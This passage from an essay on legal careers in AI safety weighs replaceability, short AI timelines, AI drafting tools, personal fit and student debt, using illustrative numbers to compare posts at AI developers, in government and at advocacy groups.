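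Developers don't publish the size of their legal departments, but they can hire outside firms whenever a case grows, so one more in-house lawyer adds little capacity to fight a lawsuit. That lawyer can, however, add judgement about which disputes to fight.

Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The count doesn't measure what anyone achieved in the meetings, but one more advocate would have made a noticeable difference to civil society's total.

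### "Someone else would do it anyway"

In the comparison at the start of this section, the developer's lawyer got credit only for the good that the next hire wouldn't have done, but was blamed for all 3 points of harm. A lawyer could fairly object that the next hire would have closed the same data-centre deal.

If the next hire would have done 2.5 of those 3 points of harm, the lawyer adds only 0.5. With an indifferent next hire, the developer post is then worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 instead of 1, which moves it from last place to first. The ranking therefore depends on whether the excuse is a good one.

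80,000 Hours doesn't think a harmful job is justified because somebody else would otherwise take it. Getting the offer is some evidence that a candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that developers are short of talent, so another recruit increases how much work they get done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model for it to count for much, and that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if somebody else would do it otherwise.

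The best counterargument is that one person hardly matters in a crowded field. An anonymous adviser quoted in the same review noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth. This argument is weaker for lawyers, because a developer's legal department has far fewer than 6,000 people and a senior post in it may have only one holder.

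The reviewers' point about modelling also applies to the case for taking the job to keep out someone worse. If nobody can estimate what the next hire would do, that case is a guess, and so is *b*. People are most likely to go wrong by applying the discount only where it suits them. In the original example, where the next hire is nearly as good, a lawyer who discounts the harm but claims all the good gets 100 × 0.06 − 0.5 = 5.5, while discounting both gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

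How far to discount the harm should depend on the task. Almost any competent lawyer would produce the same office lease in the same week, so the excuse that someone else would do the work holds there. It fails where skill changes the result, as when a gifted litigator defeats a subpoena that an average one would have lost to. Many posts also combine work that speeds up development with work on safety. One Anthropic notice is for a lawyer who will advise the team that obtains computing power and also support the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. The OpenAI compliance notice describes processes that "enable teams to move quickly while managing risk responsibly", and a lawyer who succeeds at that will help with both speed and risk management.

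The moral objection doesn't depend on any of these estimates. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Adding up the consequences suggests George should accept, but Williams thought it also matters that George would be spending his working life on what he most opposes. A lawyer at a developer is rarely in quite that position, because some of the legal work reduces risk. But someone who believes the company shouldn't be building these systems at all will probably find the job hard to bear, and may do it badly.

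### If there are only a few years

C, the value of later options, depends on having time to use them. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the people building AI expect it to transform society within a few years. The essay also describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Someone who starts a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2030, after that deadline.

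Another set of invented numbers shows how much this matters. The "window" is the period in which legal work can still affect how developers build the most dangerous systems. One lawyer starts useful work now and adds 1.2 points a year. Another trains for three years, adding nothing, and then adds 2.4 points a year.

| Length of the window | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.6 | 0 |
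| 6 years | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 years | 12.0 | 16.8 |

Training can be the better choice even when there is a good chance of a short window. If windows of three and ten years are equally likely, the expected total is 8.4 points with training and 7.8 from starting now. Starting now is better only if the chance of the short window is above about 57%. But this assumes that training doubles what the lawyer can do each year. If it raises the yearly figure to only 1.8, starting now is better when the two windows are equally likely, by 7.8 points to 6.3.

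Short forecasts favour work on decisions due in the next year or two, such as New York's first rules under the RAISE Act or the next revision of a developer's safety framework. Short forecasts count against the LawAI fellowship, which gives people two years to write scholarship and prepare for the academic job market, and against some lawsuits. A three-year lawsuit starting at the beginning of 2027 would end in 2030, although the company may change its behaviour or have to hand over documents well before then.

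Conflict rules favour working in government first, but a lawyer who expects to hold only one more job before the important decisions are made can ignore that order and take whichever open post would let them make the most difference now.

Advocates disagree about what the recent rise in political attention means. The CeSIA essay counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it, a number that has doubled roughly every five and a half months. At that pace, nearly all 535 members would have done so in less than two years, even without one more lawyer's help. The essay argues that advocates have a brief opening and must use it. The trend is probably a better reason for lawyers to draft bills than to raise the alarm, since newly worried members will need specific bills to introduce.

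The case for planning for slower progress is still strong. Forecasts may be wrong, and if dangerous systems take ten or fifteen years to arrive, the judges, agency heads and general counsel who decide what to do about them will be people who spent those years becoming senior. If every safety-minded lawyer took the most urgent job available in 2027, few of them would hold those positions. 80,000 Hours also notes that skills and connections can matter more than direct impact early in a career, because a junior person has little direct impact to lose.

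Some jobs are reasonably good choices whether AI progress is fast or slow. A lawyer on a state AI team works on live cases from the first month, and Anthropic's job notice lists experience with SB 53 and with regulators among the qualifications the company is looking for. So a junior lawyer on such a team isn't giving up much if progress turns out to be slow.

### When AI does the drafting

AI systems can already search case law, summarise thousands of documents and draft a passable contract or brief. These abilities narrow the gap between *a* and *b* wherever a lawyer's advantage was speed or technical skill. If better tools lift the developer's next hire from 0.05 to 0.06, the careful lawyer in the original example adds nothing.

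The gap between a safety-minded lawyer and an indifferent one should last longer where it comes from what the lawyer chooses to do. An AI model can find the clause that requires an outside test, but an indifferent lawyer may never ask it to look, or may ask it for a way around the clause. Courts and clients also need a licensed person to sign filings and answer for them. A safety-minded lawyer should therefore prefer jobs that carry some authority over decisions, rather than jobs that mainly involve producing text.

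Small organisations may gain the most from AI. Three lawyers at a nonprofit couldn't read a million pages from a developer, but with AI they can find the few hundred that matter. Developers will use the same tools, perhaps newer versions, to prepare their defence. An advocate suing a developer would also need to consider carefully whether to put a client's confidential papers into that developer's product.

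The tools make a law degree a riskier investment for students. Firms have traditionally trained young lawyers on research and document review, and they may hire fewer people if software does that work. If so, it will be harder to get the ten years of experience that the best posts require.

### Fit, debt and changing one's mind

Personal fit can easily outweigh the differences between employers. If the lawyer in the government example has a talent for investigations and would achieve 0.09 instead of 0.05, the post is worth 60 × (0.09 − 0.03) = 3.6, three times as much as before. Better options later could not plausibly make up for taking a job the lawyer does badly.

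The jobs suit different people. For jobs at AI developers, 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand AI risk very well and resist incentives and social pressure better than most. It also looks for good social skills when the job depends on persuasion, as most in-house legal work does. Someone who enjoys open argument and hates internal politics will probably achieve more in a state office or an advocacy group.

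Debt can decide where a lawyer works before they consider how much difference they would make in each place. According to 80,000 Hours, three years at many top private law schools cost about $210,000 before rent and food at 2021 prices, while some state universities charged residents less than $20,000 a year. A lawyer who owes $210,000 may feel unable to live on a public salary that would be enough for someone without debt.

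Two kinds of help with student loans make public work more affordable than it looks. Most top law schools run programmes that help graduates in lower-paid public-interest jobs repay their loans. At the more generous schools, these can leave a graduate with around $40,000 a year, and sometimes more, after taxes and loan payments. The federal government also forgives the balance of its direct student loans after a borrower has made 120 monthly payments while working full time for a government or an eligible nonprofit. Payments made while working for a developer don't count. The ten-year wait is also a problem for lawyers who expect AI to advance quickly, because a borrower six years in has a strong financial reason to stay in public work even if a developer offers them a more useful job.

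A well-paid lawyer could donate to advocacy groups instead of working for one. The gap between Anthropic's lowest salary for regulatory counsel and California's starting pay is larger than a LawAI fellow's salary, though taxes would take part of the difference. Donating makes sense if advocacy groups are short of money rather than lawyers. The donor would also still be working for the developer, with whatever harm that involves.

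People's values can change during training as well as on the job. 80,000 Hours warns that law students spend three years among classmates competing for corporate jobs, and that many who arrive planning a policy career end up practising law instead. In the formula, this kind of drift lowers *a*. If the developer's lawyer starts at 0.06 and falls to 0.05 by the third year, they are doing no more good than the person they kept out would have done, while the harm continues. So the estimate is worth redoing every year.
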